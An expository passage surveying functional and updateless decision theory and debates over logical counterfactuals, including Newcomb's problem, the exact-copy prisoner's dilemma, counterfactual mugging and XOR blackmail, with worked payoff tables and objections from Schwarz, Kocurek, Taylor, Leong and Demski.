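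When the agent supposes that its decision function returns a different output, it changes everything that depends on that function and holds everything else fixed. This approach differs from the older theories in problems that involve predictors or mere correlations. In the philosopher Brian Skyrms's smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, while smoking itself is harmless.

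| What the agent imagines changing with its action | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical effects of the action | yes | yes | yes |
| An earlier prediction based on a model of the agent | yes | no | yes |
| A lesion that is more common among people who act this way | yes | no | no |

A functional agent therefore takes one box and smokes. An evidential agent takes one box and does not smoke, and a causal agent takes both boxes and smokes. (Yudkowsky and Soares think philosophers should abandon the smoking example. If everyone with the lesion reasoned evidentially, none of them would smoke, and the correlation that frightens the agent would not exist.)

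### Choosing without an act probability

The functional agent sets the value of *F* directly, so it never divides by the probability of an action. If a Newcomb predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, setting *F* to one box gives a 0.99 probability that the opaque box is full, and setting *F* to both boxes gives a probability of 0.01. The expected payoffs are $990,000 and $11,000. An evidential agent gets the same figures as long as it is unsure what it will do, but a functional agent gets them even when it is certain what it will do.

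Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent that is sure it will take one box, and so nearly sure that the box is full, would still not switch to taking both. To consider taking both, it has to imagine its function returning a different output, and the prediction depends on that output. It therefore values taking both boxes at $11,000, whatever it believes about the box.

Their Cosmic Ray Problem shows why it matters that this confidence plays no part in the calculation. It resembles Demski and Garrabrant's case of the agent that almost always goes left. An agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes it take the opposite option from the one it would have taken, and it then has to pay $1,000 for a medical check-up. An evidential agent that believes it almost always takes the $1 expects to lose $900 if it takes the $100, because doing so would probably mean a cosmic ray had struck.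 It therefore takes the $1. A functional agent supposes that its procedure returns "take the $100". This doesn't change the chance of a cosmic ray, so the agent expects almost exactly $100, whatever it previously believed it would do.

A causal agent also evaluates an action by setting it, but the values it calculates can still depend on how likely it thinks it is to take each action. In a problem that Gibbard and Harper popularised, a man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. Death goes to whichever city he has predicted the man will be in, and his predictions are always right. The man can stay or flee to Aleppo. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, fleeing costs the equivalent of $1,000 and surviving is worth $1,000,000.

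If the man follows causal decision theory, he holds Death's location fixed while he compares the cities. But his probability that Death will be in Damascus equals his probability that he will stay there, because he knows that Death predicts perfectly.

| Probability that he stays | Causal value of staying | Causal value of fleeing | Functional value of staying | Functional value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
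| 0.9 | $100,000 | $899,000 | $0 | −$1,000 |
| 0.5005 | $499,500 | $499,500 | $0 | −$1,000 |
| 0.1 | $900,000 | $99,000 | $0 | −$1,000 |

The more confident he is that he will stay, the better fleeing looks, and the less confident he is, the worse it looks. The method Joyce applies to the would-be assassin of King Alfred would settle his confidence of staying at 0.5005, where the two cities are equally attractive. The functional agent stays in Damascus because Death will find it in either city and staying is cheaper.

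Someone offers to sell the man a coin for $1 whose flip even Death cannot predict. If he lets the coin choose his city, he has a one-half chance of living, and his expected value is $499,500. At his resting point the causal agent already values each city at $499,500, so he declines the coin, even though he knows he will die without it. Yudkowsky and Soares find this wildly irrational. Causal theorists generally don't accept such cases as refutations, and some regard Damascus as a problem in which any choice will look wrong afterwards.

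### The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

Two copies of an agent sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. They reason in exactly the same way, and both know this. Each cares only about its own winnings, which Yudkowsky and Soares set as follows.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the agent follows causal decision theory, it holds the copy's move fixed and defects, because defecting earns it $1,000 more whether the copy cooperates or defects. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem has the same $1,000 advantage. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and get $1,000 each.

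A functional agent considers two suppositions. If its procedure returns "cooperate", it and its copy both cooperate and it gets $1,000,000. If its procedure returns "defect", both defect and it gets $1,000. It therefore cooperates. It never considers the outcomes in which it gets $1,001,000 or $0, because each would require the same function to return two different outputs for the same input. It also doesn't need to estimate how likely the copy is to cooperate. An evidential agent also cooperates, but it does so because its cooperating would be evidence that the copy will too.

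The causal theorist replies that the copy makes its own move, which stays the same whatever the agent does. Yudkowsky and Soares think this reply requires us to imagine the agent's hand moving differently while its decision function stays the same, which is like imagining a working calculator that shows the wrong answer, 3159, for 6288 + 1048. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed their paper, denies in *On Functional Decision Theory* that causal theorists imagine this. He says that when we consider what would happen if someone took one box, we imagine a person whose decision procedure chose one box.

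His correction seems right, but the disagreement remains, because a causal theorist can suppose that the agent's procedure returns a different output and still hold the copy's move fixed. The functional theorist has to justify changing both together, and does so by claiming that the two outputs are one mathematical fact.

### Supposing a mathematical fact to be false

If the function returns "cooperate", it does so as necessarily as 6288 + 1048 equals 7336. Supposing that it returns "defect" therefore means supposing a mathematical falsehood, and no general rule determines what else would then be different. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory. They would like an operation that takes any mathematical sentence and gives the probabilities that would hold if it were true, such as the probability of the Riemann hypothesis if the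 twin prime conjecture were false. They do not know how to define one, so the agent is given a diagram that already shows what depends on its output. Statisticians can often work out causal diagrams from observation and experiment, but nobody has a comparable method for working out what depends on a function's output.

One reply is that the agent only has to judge how a prediction would change if its procedure returned something else, not how arithmetic in general would change. People often notice that someone is predicting them and think sensibly about what would follow. Mathematicians also reason comfortably from the supposition that the twin prime conjecture is false, though that may well be impossible.

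The comparison with mathematicians applies only to an agent that does not yet know its output. Nobody knows whether the twin prime conjecture is true, so someone who supposes it false need not ignore anything they know. But a functional agent is meant to suppose that it takes both boxes even when it is certain it will not. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to asking what properties elliptic curves would have if Fermat's last theorem were false. An expert may have definite opinions about this, but they come from knowing which parts of the proof to give up, and the agent needs some equivalent of that knowledge.

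They also argue that causal theorists are no better off. A deterministic agent can take only one action, so a causal theorist also has to imagine something that could not have happened. But the laws of nature and the earlier state of the world rule out any other action, and these could have been different without contradiction, whereas arithmetic could not.

### Two attempts at a formal rule

Soares and Fallenstein tried two ways of making these suppositions precise, and tested both on a prisoner's dilemma between exact copies, with smaller payoffs. If both players cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

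One method uses a diagram with a node for the algorithm and arrows from it to both players' moves. Setting the node to "cooperate" gives a payoff of 2, and setting it to "defect" gives 1. The result is right, but only because the person drawing the diagram knew that both players ran the same algorithm. An agent would have to recognise for itself that the algorithms were the same, even if its opponent's program were written in another programming language or deliberately obscured.

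The agent needs to recognise opponents that only sometimes act as it does, as well as exact copies. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent that does the same as the agent 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent should still cooperate. To work this out, it needs a diagram in which the opponent's move depends on both the agent's algorithm and chance. If it instead treats the opponent's move as independent of its algorithm, with probability *p* of cooperation, it calculates that cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting 2*p* + 1, so it defects.

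Even if every algorithm were in its place, the agent would need a rule for how a change in one affects the others. The easy case is an opponent that refers to the agent's program. But some algorithms correlate with the agent's without referring to it, and some opponents use a rough model of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein could not say how much a change in the agent's output should affect what these algorithms and opponents do.

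The other method replaces the diagram with the proof search from the blackmail case. The agent starts with the best outcome and finds no proof that either action yields 3, because the players always match. It then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, so it cooperates, without needing anyone to point out the copy.

Against the opponent that copies only 80 per cent of the time, neither action has a provable outcome, so the algorithm returns whichever action comes first alphabetically. Here that is "cooperate", but if the options were "aid" and "abandon", it would return "abandon". To use expected utilities instead of proofs, it would have to condition on its algorithm returning an output that it does not return, which has probability zero. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic the algorithm would break by returning that output and how that would affect other logical statements,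 but they are not sure that these questions have meaningful answers.

### Schwarz's objections to impossible suppositions

Schwarz thinks the problem is more than a missing method. Mathematicians suppose impossible things, such as that there is a largest prime, in order to derive a contradiction. In such proofs they accept every consequence of the supposition, however absurd. If the functional agent's suppositions worked like this, it would conclude that taking both boxes would leave the opaque box empty, and also that the box would contain a million dollars and a round square.

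To avoid this, the agent must accept some consequences of the supposition and reject others, and its probabilities may then become incoherent. It presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic while it supposes the false output, since an agent that was unsure whether 0 equals 1 could not evaluate anything. But elementary arithmetic implies that its function does not return that output, so the agent would be certain of the premises of a valid argument and also certain that the conclusion was false, which the rules of probability forbid. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that their theory is covered by a theorem by Joyce, which derives the maximisation of expected utility from simpler principles. Schwarz objects that the theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

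He also asks what the agent should hold fixed about its other decisions. The same procedure handles every problem the agent will ever face. If supposing a different output in one problem also changes the output in another, the agent may choose an action in the first problem because of the benefits of a different action in the second.

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek answers the charge of incoherence by separating two uses of words such as "not". An agent supposing something impossible may use "not" in a way that lets it accept both a sentence and its negation. A theorist describing the agent can keep the ordinary "not" and assign probabilities that obey the usual rules. On this view, supposing that a mathematical truth is false means reinterpreting the words that state it, much as we can work out what would follow if "planet" were defined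 differently.

This removes the formal contradiction, but the agent still has to choose among very many reinterpretations. In some of them, the prediction stays the same when the procedure returns "both boxes". Kocurek concedes that which reinterpretations are reasonable depends on the context, and that in a sense the problem remains. He suggests that artificial agents could learn which dependencies yield the most utility, but this again raises the difficulties of learning about actions that the agent does not take.

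### Which proposition the agent supposes

Schwarz and Kocurek also doubt that the agent needs to suppose anything impossible. If Anna's favourite number is 7, "if Anna's favourite number were even" could mean the impossible "if 7 were even" or the possible "if Anna preferred some even number". Similarly, "if the agent's decision algorithm returned 'both boxes'" contradicts mathematics only if it is about the particular function that the agent actually uses, rather than whichever function the agent would use in the imagined situation.

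Kocurek thinks that the harmless reading gives the verdicts functional decision theorists want, including taking one box in Newcomb's problem and staying in Damascus. He also thinks it suits human beings better, since few people know what function describes their decisions. The two readings coincide only for an agent that stays certain which function it uses even while it supposes a different output. A person might get into that position through years of therapy or a series of brain scans, and an artificial agent might do so through access to its own source code. Kocurek, a causal decision theorist, concludes that the problem of impossible suppositions is real but rare.

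Yudkowsky and Soares considered an agent that asks what would happen if it decided by a different function, and found that this "does not save us any trouble". The predictor studied the function the agent actually uses, so to get the right answer in Newcomb's problem, the agent must also imagine that the predictor's model behaved like the substitute function. On the harmless reading, that match can have an ordinary explanation, because the predictor would have found different evidence if the agent had been of a different sort.

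Two agents can also come to share a function independently. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine humans and aliens who separately discover the same decision theory. If a human supposes that she had followed a different theory, she has no reason to think the aliens would have too. In a prisoner's dilemma with one of them, the harmless supposition therefore seems to favour defection, while the impossible one favours cooperation.

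Schwarz suggests that the agent suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses *a* in this problem", and he gives a case in which limiting the supposition to the agent leads to a better result. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. The man would rather exist miserably than never have existed. For illustration, suppose that a childless life is worth 100, a miserable life with children is worth 20 and never existing is worth 0, and that the father followed the theory with probability 0.9.

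| What the man supposes | Value of having children | Value of not having them |
|---|---|---|
| The shared procedure returns this choice | 20 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 |
| He alone is the kind of person who makes this choice | 20 | 100 |

The functional theorist has children, and is miserable as a result, to secure an existence he already has. One of Schwarz's readers objected that the story is impossible if every ancestor reasoned this way, because the first ancestor would have had no such father to worry about. Schwarz answered that he meant a case in which the father only probably made the same choice as the son, and that he saw no statistical sense in which functional agents did better in it. The case is uncomfortable for the theory because it has the same structure as the exact-copy dilemma, in that father and son run one procedure and the son imagines both their choices changing together.

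### Taylor's two alternatives

Jessica Taylor, in *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, wants to do without impossible suppositions. She imagines a robot that learns its source code, A, and then takes action X, although it felt free to take action Y. Later it runs A and finds that A returns X. To say that it could have taken Y, the robot seems to need a world in which A returns Y. No such world is coherent, and Taylor doubts that anyone will ever give a good account of one.

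One alternative is to deny that there are facts about what would have happened. On this view, there are only the actions the robot takes and the observations it makes. While the robot is undecided, it can use material conditionals to work out what each action guarantees, as proof-searching agents do. Once it has calculated its action, those conditionals become trivial, and it has nothing left to discover about Y.

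The drawback is that which possibilities are open depends on the reasoner. A faster computer that already knows the robot will take X finds the same conditionals trivial, so it cannot use them to judge whether X is a good choice. The robot can run into the same problem if it becomes sure of its action too soon. Taylor grants that such an agent would probably need the chicken rule and would then have trouble at the Troll Bridge.

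She prefers to let the source code depend on the agent's policy. If the robot had taken Y in these circumstances, its code could not have been A. It would have been some other code, B, and the robot would have seen B when it looked. The supposed world is then coherent. A proof that A returns X causes no problem, because it doesn't apply to a robot that runs B, so the robot doesn't need the chicken rule. The supposition does change the past, since the programmers must have written B instead of A. That requires some random event, the initial state of the universe or even the laws of physics to have been different.

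In the comments on Taylor's post, Demski objects that a world where the decision procedure returns a different output might have little in common with the real one. Suppose an agent has learned over many rounds that the left path pays 10 and the right path 5. To evaluate going right, it must imagine having code that goes right despite that experience. Perhaps agents with such code mostly live in worlds where this problem hardly ever occurs and where the right path is likely to pay 100. The agent would then go right, even though the right path it actually faces pays 5.

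He adds a version in which the agent never learns. Some of the programs it might have had go left except on about every tenth round. If a tenth of the worlds containing such programs are extremely good, then whenever the agent has gone left more than about 90 per cent of the time, going right begins to look like evidence that it lives in one of those extremely good worlds.

Taylor replies that the alternative is stranger. If an agent built to maximise a certain utility goes right, then either going right maximises that utility, the agent is maximising something else, or it isn't a maximiser. Someone who holds the code fixed must conclude that going right is best, which is Drescher's inference again. Taylor finds it easier to believe that the agent has different code. But she acknowledges that her approach will have much in common with evidential decision theory, because the agent treats its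 action as a sign of what sort of agent it is. Demski found the idea more plausible after the exchange, though he still expected his objection to hold.

Another commenter proposed keeping the imagined world as close as possible to the real one by giving the robot code identical to A except that it returns Y in this situation. Taylor accepts this as one way to carry out her idea, but warns that a special case in the code may be just the kind of stupid reason for acting that a troll would punish. The proposal amounts to applying Dai's "return 6" substitution to the robot's own code, and the robot would still have to decide whether a copy of it in another room also has the altered code.

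## Choosing from a state that does not yet know the choice

Taylor's robot can treat Y as open only until it runs its code and finds that the code returns X. Under updateless decision theory, an agent returns to such an earlier state, its prior, whenever it chooses, and picks the best policy from there. It uses what it has learned since to determine which part of the policy to carry out, but not to rule out any policy.

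### Choosing an action or a whole policy

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write out two versions of the theory. Let π(*o*) be the action that a policy π gives for an observation *o*, and let π* be the agent's own policy. In Wei Dai's original version, now called UDT 1.0, an agent that observes *o* takes the action *a* with the highest value of

E[*U* | π*(*o*) = *a*]

The expectation comes from the prior. An ordinary evidential agent would also condition on having observed *o*.

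Dai noticed that an agent of this kind can fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second try, and asks again. The agent knows throughout that it gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. Suppose its prior assigns a probability of 0.8 to its pressing red on the other try. The expected value of pressing red is then 0.8 × $5 = $4 and that of pressing green is 0.2 × $10 = $2, so it presses red. If it reasons this way on both tries, it gets $5 rather than $10. Its choice depends on the probability it assigns to its own action on the other try, not to the action it is now choosing.

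Dai's later version, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once, by maximising

E[*U* | π* = π]

"Green both times" is worth $10 and "red both times" $5, so the agent presses green whatever it expected itself to do. Choosing this way requires a much larger calculation, and Demski and colleagues think no powerful agent could realistically decide its response to every possible observation at once.

Both formulas condition on a statement about the agent's own policy. Demski and colleagues point out that "I do *a*" is neither a contradiction nor a tautology as long as the agent does not know the details of that policy. If the prior gave some policy a probability of zero, conditioning on that policy would again require dividing by zero, so the prior must give every policy a positive probability. It must also correctly describe how outcomes depend on the policy, which positive probabilities alone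 do not ensure.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Suppose both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in the large box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box after seeing the million there. The agent sees the million.

An evidential agent now knows what the large box holds, so taking one box is no longer good news about its contents. Taking both is worth $1,000 more, and the evidential agent joins the causal agent in taking both. (Neither is likely to get the chance, because the predictor leaves the box empty for agents like these.)

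An updateless agent compares four policies using its prior, before it has looked. The right-hand column assumes a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time about what the agent would do if it saw a full box.

| If the large box is full | If it is empty | Perfect predictor | 99 per cent accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| Takes one box | Takes both | $1,000,000 | $990,010 |
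| Takes both | Takes one box | $0 | $10,010 |
| Takes both | Takes both | $1,000 | $11,000 |

The best policy with the fallible predictor is to take only the large box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. Its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. Seeing the million doesn't change these figures, so the agent takes only the large box and leaves the visible $1,000.

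The best policy depends on which situation the predictor considers. Suppose it fills the large box if it predicts that the agent would leave the small box behind on seeing the large one *empty*. With a perfect predictor, the best policy is then to take only the large box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. An agent with this policy receives $1,001,000, because its willingness to leave with nothing ensures that the large box is full.

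### Deleting what one knows about one's own decision

If the predictor is perfect, an agent that sees the million can infer that it won't take both boxes, since the million would not be there if it were going to. Chris_Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, concludes that it doesn't strictly make sense to ask what the agent should do in this situation, because only one action is consistent with it. Leong instead asks what the agent should do in an imagined state of knowledge, constructed by erasing some of what the agent knows. Several actions are consistent with that state, so the agent can compare them without supposing anything impossible.

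The difficulty is in deciding what to erase. For illustration, here are three deletions an agent looking at the full box could make.

| What the agent deletes | What it keeps | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its conclusion about its choice | The full box and the perfect predictor | $1,000,000 | inconsistent |
| Its choice and the predictor's reliability | The full box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
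| Its choice and the contents of the box | The perfect predictor | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

If the agent deletes only its conclusion, it can draw that conclusion again. The other two deletions both leave coherent alternatives, but they support opposite choices. Coherence therefore does not settle the disagreement, which is the familiar one between causal decision theorists and their critics.

The problem also arises without predictors. An agent that knows it maximises utility can work out its own action whenever no two options tie, so on Leong's account it would have to delete some of its knowledge before almost any choice.

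A commenter on the proposal objected that "forgetting" leaves so much unspecified that it hardly reduces the problem. The commenter thought that saying a rule for forgetting would give us logical counterfactuals was not much better than saying a theory of logical counterfactuals would give us decision theory. Forgetting also sounded to the commenter like a tool for theorists, who can rewrite a problem before analysing it, rather than something an agent inside the problem does. Leong answered that broad approaches in ethics leave just as much open at first, and that it should be easier to justify caring about consistent alternatives than about inconsistent ones. Leong also admitted having spent little time on how to choose what to forget.

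### Facts the agent has already computed

When an updateless agent chooses, it forgets everything it has learned since its prior. This works well when the uncertainty is about a coin toss. In counterfactual mugging, which Nesov described in 2009, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has seen heads gains nothing by paying. Judged from the prior, however, paying on heads is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, so the updateless agent pays.

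If the coin is replaced with the parity of a distant digit of pi, an ideal Bayesian is certain of the digit before observing anything. If the agent is deterministic and knows its own code, it is certain of its own action too. Setting observations aside does not remove this certainty, because the agent did not get it from observation.

A real reasoner learns logical facts by calculating, so at first it does not know them. The logical inductors of Garrabrant and colleagues model this process. But *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains that a logical inductor's beliefs do not come from updating a fixed prior, so it has no prior to go back to.

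The post uses another variant of the five-and-ten problem to show what this costs. The agent knows whether a certain bit is 0 or 1. A much more powerful predictor does not know the bit, but can tell what the agent would do in either case. The agent keeps the note it takes. If the bit is 1, the agent also receives a large reward, provided the predictor expects it would have taken the $5 if the bit had been 0. With a reward of $100 and both bit values equally likely, the policies compare as follows.

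| If the bit is 0 | If the bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the $10 | Takes the $10 | $10.00 |
| Takes the $10 | Takes the $5 | $7.50 |
| Takes the $5 | Takes the $5 | $55.00 |
| Takes the $5 | Takes the $10 | $57.50 |

An agent that chooses after learning the bit takes the $10 either way. If the bit is 0, there is no reward. If it is 1, the reward depends on what the agent would have done had the bit been 0, which it is not now deciding. Garrabrant thinks such situations are common. Much like poker players, people who have no secret may behave as if they might have one, despite some social disadvantage, so that their behaviour doesn't reveal when they do have one.

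An attempt to repair this used universal inductors, which are roughly logical inductors that never see any theorems. According to *a failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors*, the attempt confused uncertainty about which logical theory one is in with uncertainty about what a computation returns. An updateless agent needs the second kind of uncertainty.

### Averaging over a sequence of problems

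*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* looks for a substitute that does not require the agent to forget anything. The predictor now asks for $100 if the digit is even and pays $10,000 if it is odd, on the same condition as before. An agent that knows the digit is even gains nothing by paying in this case. But it could also consider a long series of such problems, one for each successive digit of pi. If about half the digits are odd, an agent that always pays averages $4,950 per problem, and one that always refuses averages nothing.

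The proposed agent has a finite list of strategies and starts with one of them. Before each decision, it works out what each strategy would have earned on average over the problems so far. It switches only if another strategy is ahead of its current one by more than a small margin, which stops it from switching forever between strategies that are nearly equal. The post proves that the agent's own average ends up at most that margin below the best strategy's, provided that every strategy's average converges and the effects of early mistakes fade. If one early choice affects every later result, the agent doesn't take this into account and the guarantee fails.

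To calculate what another strategy would have earned, the agent has to know what would have happened if it had acted differently. The post assumes a formal system that supplies this knowledge and that we trust at least as much as our own intuition. The five-and-ten problem is then "solved by decree". If the system implies that taking the $10 would have been worse, then it would have been worse. The post leaves the action-outcome mapping unexplained and addresses only what an agent with such a mapping could do about logical facts it already knows.

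Even with a perfect mapping, whether the agent pays depends on the choice of sequence. If the sequence contains only the even digits, always paying loses $100 on average, so the agent refuses, even though the digit, the request and the rest of its situation in the world are the same. The sequence plays the same role as a prior in ordinary updateless decision theory, because it determines the range of cases the agent prepares for. The post offers only a rule of thumb for choosing it, which is that a broader sequence is usually better.

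### Choosing a policy at an early stage of reasoning

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* uses the stages of a single logical inductor instead. The agent runs the inductor for a short time and uses its rough early beliefs to choose a policy, which is a program that takes the inductor's later, better beliefs as input and returns an action. The agent then runs the inductor for much longer and gives the resulting beliefs to the policy. It can use everything it has learned, but only in the way it chose when it knew less.

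In counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, the agent chooses to pay as long as the early stage comes before it has calculated the digit. The method also helps when the agent has time to calculate exactly what a Newcomb predictor will do, while the predictor can only reason about the agent in general terms. An agent that acts on its latest beliefs already knows what is in the box, so it takes both, and a predictor that foresees this leaves the box empty. If the agent instead chooses its policy at a stage simple enough for the predictor to reproduce, the predictor can respond to that policy, so the best policy is to predictably take one box.

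It is hard to say how early the stage should be. If it is too late, the agent already knows the digit and refuses to pay, but if it is too early, the agent's beliefs are not yet sensible and it may choose its policy to suit crazy possibilities. The post calls the method a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on this. A reader warned that an agent that forgets too much may give up control to entities we do not think exist, while one that forgets too little may miss chances to cooperate.

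Sometimes an agent has no early enough stage at which to choose its policy. In the post's example, a creator runs an agent only after checking that its code would lead it to plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting flowers but prefers it to never existing. It plants them if it chooses its policy before it knows that it exists. But if its axioms describe it, or if its senses have fed it data from the beginning, there was never a time when it didn't know that it existed.

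The method also fails at the Troll Bridge. The early stage has to advance as the agent faces later problems, so it eventually finds the proof that crossing is a bad idea, however slowly it advances.

An outside analyst can treat a decision problem as a function and try out different agents in it. The post argues that an agent inside the problem cannot do this, but can recover something similar by backing up to an early stage and conditioning on its policy there. Each stage gives the agent a different function, and none is the correct one. On this view, the counterfactual question of what would have followed from an untaken action has an answer only once we specify how much the agent is supposed to have worked out.

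### Making bad outcomes inconsistent

In *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), which contains his replies to an anonymous correspondent, Soares thinks the agent need not be troubled that most of its options are impossible. A deterministic program rules out every action but one, and Soares regards this as its purpose. Its programmer writes it so that returning a bad action would be a contradiction, just as the programmer of tax software makes it a contradiction for the computer to do anything but the tax return.

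His main example is a problem called XOR blackmail. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An accurate and honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. It sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and will not pay. The last column is calculated with an illustrative 1 per cent chance of termites.

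| Her policy | If she has termites | If she has none | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on receiving the letter | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

When the letter arrives, an evidential agent reasons that if she pays, she has no termites, and if she refuses, she has them, so she pays. The correspondent found this argument appealing and suggested that refusing is the best policy before the letter arrives but paying is best afterward. Soares disagrees, because paying has no effect on the termites. Her policy controls only whether she gets the letter when she has termites or when she does not.

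If she refuses, it is a contradiction for her to hold the letter in a house without termites. Soares writes that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". She will never find herself in that situation, but the predictor had to imagine her in it to decide whether to send the letter.

Leong finds it strange to say that a choice makes an outcome inconsistent when the outcome was inconsistent all along. If the world and the agent are fully specified, it is unclear which of the inconsistent options the agent could have chosen. Leong prefers to speak of a program that receives an input describing a situation. The program can have an answer to that input even if having that answer means the situation never arises. A commenter replied that the literal reading is fine, and imagined a predictor that cooks only meals it predicts a guest will eat. A guest who sees a pudding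 he hates can infer that he is going to eat it. He should be someone who would refuse it, because then nobody will serve it to him.

Whether a problem can arise may therefore depend on which agent faces it. Soares gives a version of the Cosmic Ray Problem in which the agent knows that it takes the $100 if and only if a cosmic ray has struck it. An evidential agent believes this and takes the $1, so the statement stays true. A causal agent takes the $100 without being struck, which makes the statement false, so this problem can arise for the evidential agent but not for the causal one.

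### Calibrated decision problems

In a 2026 essay, Demski turns this observation into a definition. Decision theorists usually describe a problem by giving the agent's beliefs and available actions, then ask what it should do. Demski calls this a decision point. He defines a decision *problem* as a function that takes a whole decision procedure as input and returns, possibly with some randomness, a utility and a record of what happened. The function may call the procedure several times, at different decision points, including ones that a predictor only imagines, but it is not allowed to read the procedure's code.

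A problem is calibrated for a decision procedure if the beliefs it gives to agents who use that procedure match what happens when such agents face the problem. The smoking lesion problem is not calibrated for causal decision theory, because the agent is supposed to believe that smoking is correlated with the lesion, but if everyone in the population follows causal decision theory, they all smoke, and smoking is no evidence of the lesion. Demski thinks it makes little sense to criticise a procedure for how it performs in a problem that gives its users false beliefs about people like themselves. He reads the philosopher David Lewis as disagreeing, because Lewis thinks decision theory should also give good advice to people who lack self-knowledge. Demski grants that real agents are often mistaken, but would replace calibration only with a realistic account of how they learn.

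The calibration requirement was meant to make the comparison between actions fair, but it brings back an old difficulty. Suppose a deterministic procedure always takes the $10 at a certain decision point. It never takes the $5 there, so calibrated beliefs must give taking the $5 a probability of zero. An evidential agent then cannot calculate an expected utility for taking the $5, so it cannot compare the two actions.

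An evidential agent could ignore actions that have probability zero. But if its beliefs assign probability zero to taking the $10, it will take the $5, and its beliefs will turn out to be perfectly calibrated. Demski counts this as a real defect, because an agent that learns from experience can likewise keep avoiding an action based on a belief it hardly ever tests.

With transparent boxes, one must also decide which consultations of the agent count when judging calibration. If the agent would take both boxes, the predictor shows it an imaginary full box and then leaves the real one empty. Demski prefers a standard that compares beliefs with the facts only where the observation really occurs, so the imaginary box does not make the problem miscalibrated. A stricter standard counts every consultation. The agent may then believe only that it *seems* to see a full box, and must assign the right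 probability to existing only in the predictor's calculation. Neal's argument for taking one box starts from the same doubt. An agent that updates on what it sees can often do well under the stricter standard, but one must decide how to count real and imagined copies.

Under the standard Demski prefers, every calibrated problem has an updateless procedure that is optimal for it, but he admits that no single procedure is optimal for all of them. A procedure receives its current beliefs and its options, but not the prior from which it is supposed to choose. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that has seen heads should pay if the coin was fair. If the coin had a 95 per cent chance of landing heads, paying is worth 0.05 × $100 − 0.95 × $10 = −$4.50, so the agent should refuse. The agent believes that the coin landed heads in both cases, so it can't distinguish them by that belief. Causal and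 evidential agents don't need to distinguish them, because they use only their current beliefs (plus causal information, for causal agents). Demski suggests giving the procedure the prior as well, but this leaves open where the prior comes from and which mathematical truths it should already include.

### Judging actions and judging policies

One can accept all these calculations and deny that they bear on what to do in front of a full box. On this view, updateless decision theory identifies the best policy and the older theories identify the best action, and that is the only reason they differ. Demski thinks the philosopher Daniel Herrmann holds this view, and finds a similar one in William MacAskill's critique of functional decision theory. Soares's correspondent reached nearly the same view, concluding that the functional agent's algorithm is the best one to have beforehand, but that someone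 who cares about how their own life goes from here should use what they now know and take the extra $1,000.

Schwarz summarises the case for functional decision theory as the claim that taking only one box when the boxes are transparent is rational because people who do so fare better. Causal theorists can reply, as they do when the box is opaque, that a profitable disposition may still lead to a mistaken choice.

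Soares replies that anyone who can keep a commitment should commit now to choosing as a functional agent would in every problem that has not yet begun. Causal agents should agree, since the commitment will affect later predictions. They would not extend it to problems that have already begun, and he thinks this refusal can lose them a great deal. In the blackmail case with the virus, suppose the researcher copied the agent's code yesterday and the agent can still rewrite itself today. A causal agent pays anyway, because nothing it does now can change the copy. Soares concedes that no argument would persuade a consistent causal agent to do otherwise. He is addressing people who have not settled on a theory and who find this result intolerable.

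Demski denies that the two sides are answering different questions. If a decision problem is a function of the whole procedure, and we judge procedures by their average result, then taking one box is better, and the action is not judged separately. But a defender of the older theories can reply that judging by the average result is already judging policies, so the definition assumes what it was supposed to show.

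His other argument avoids this weakness. He says that an agent is a collection of decisions that share a purpose, and that good advice should not set those decisions against one another. In counterfactual mugging, the agent that sees heads and refuses to pay saves $10 but costs the agent that would have seen tails $100. Advising the refusal therefore serves neither agent if both want the same thing.

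Versions of an agent that see different outcomes may not want the same thing. Demski allows that an agent might care only about the real world, and regard how the coin landed as part of what determines which world that is. Such an agent can refuse to pay without any conflict between its parts. He describes this part of his account as unfinished. On this view, the disagreement would be about the agent's preferences rather than the theory of choice, and the person looking at two full boxes would have to decide whether they care about the version of themselves who sees an empty one.
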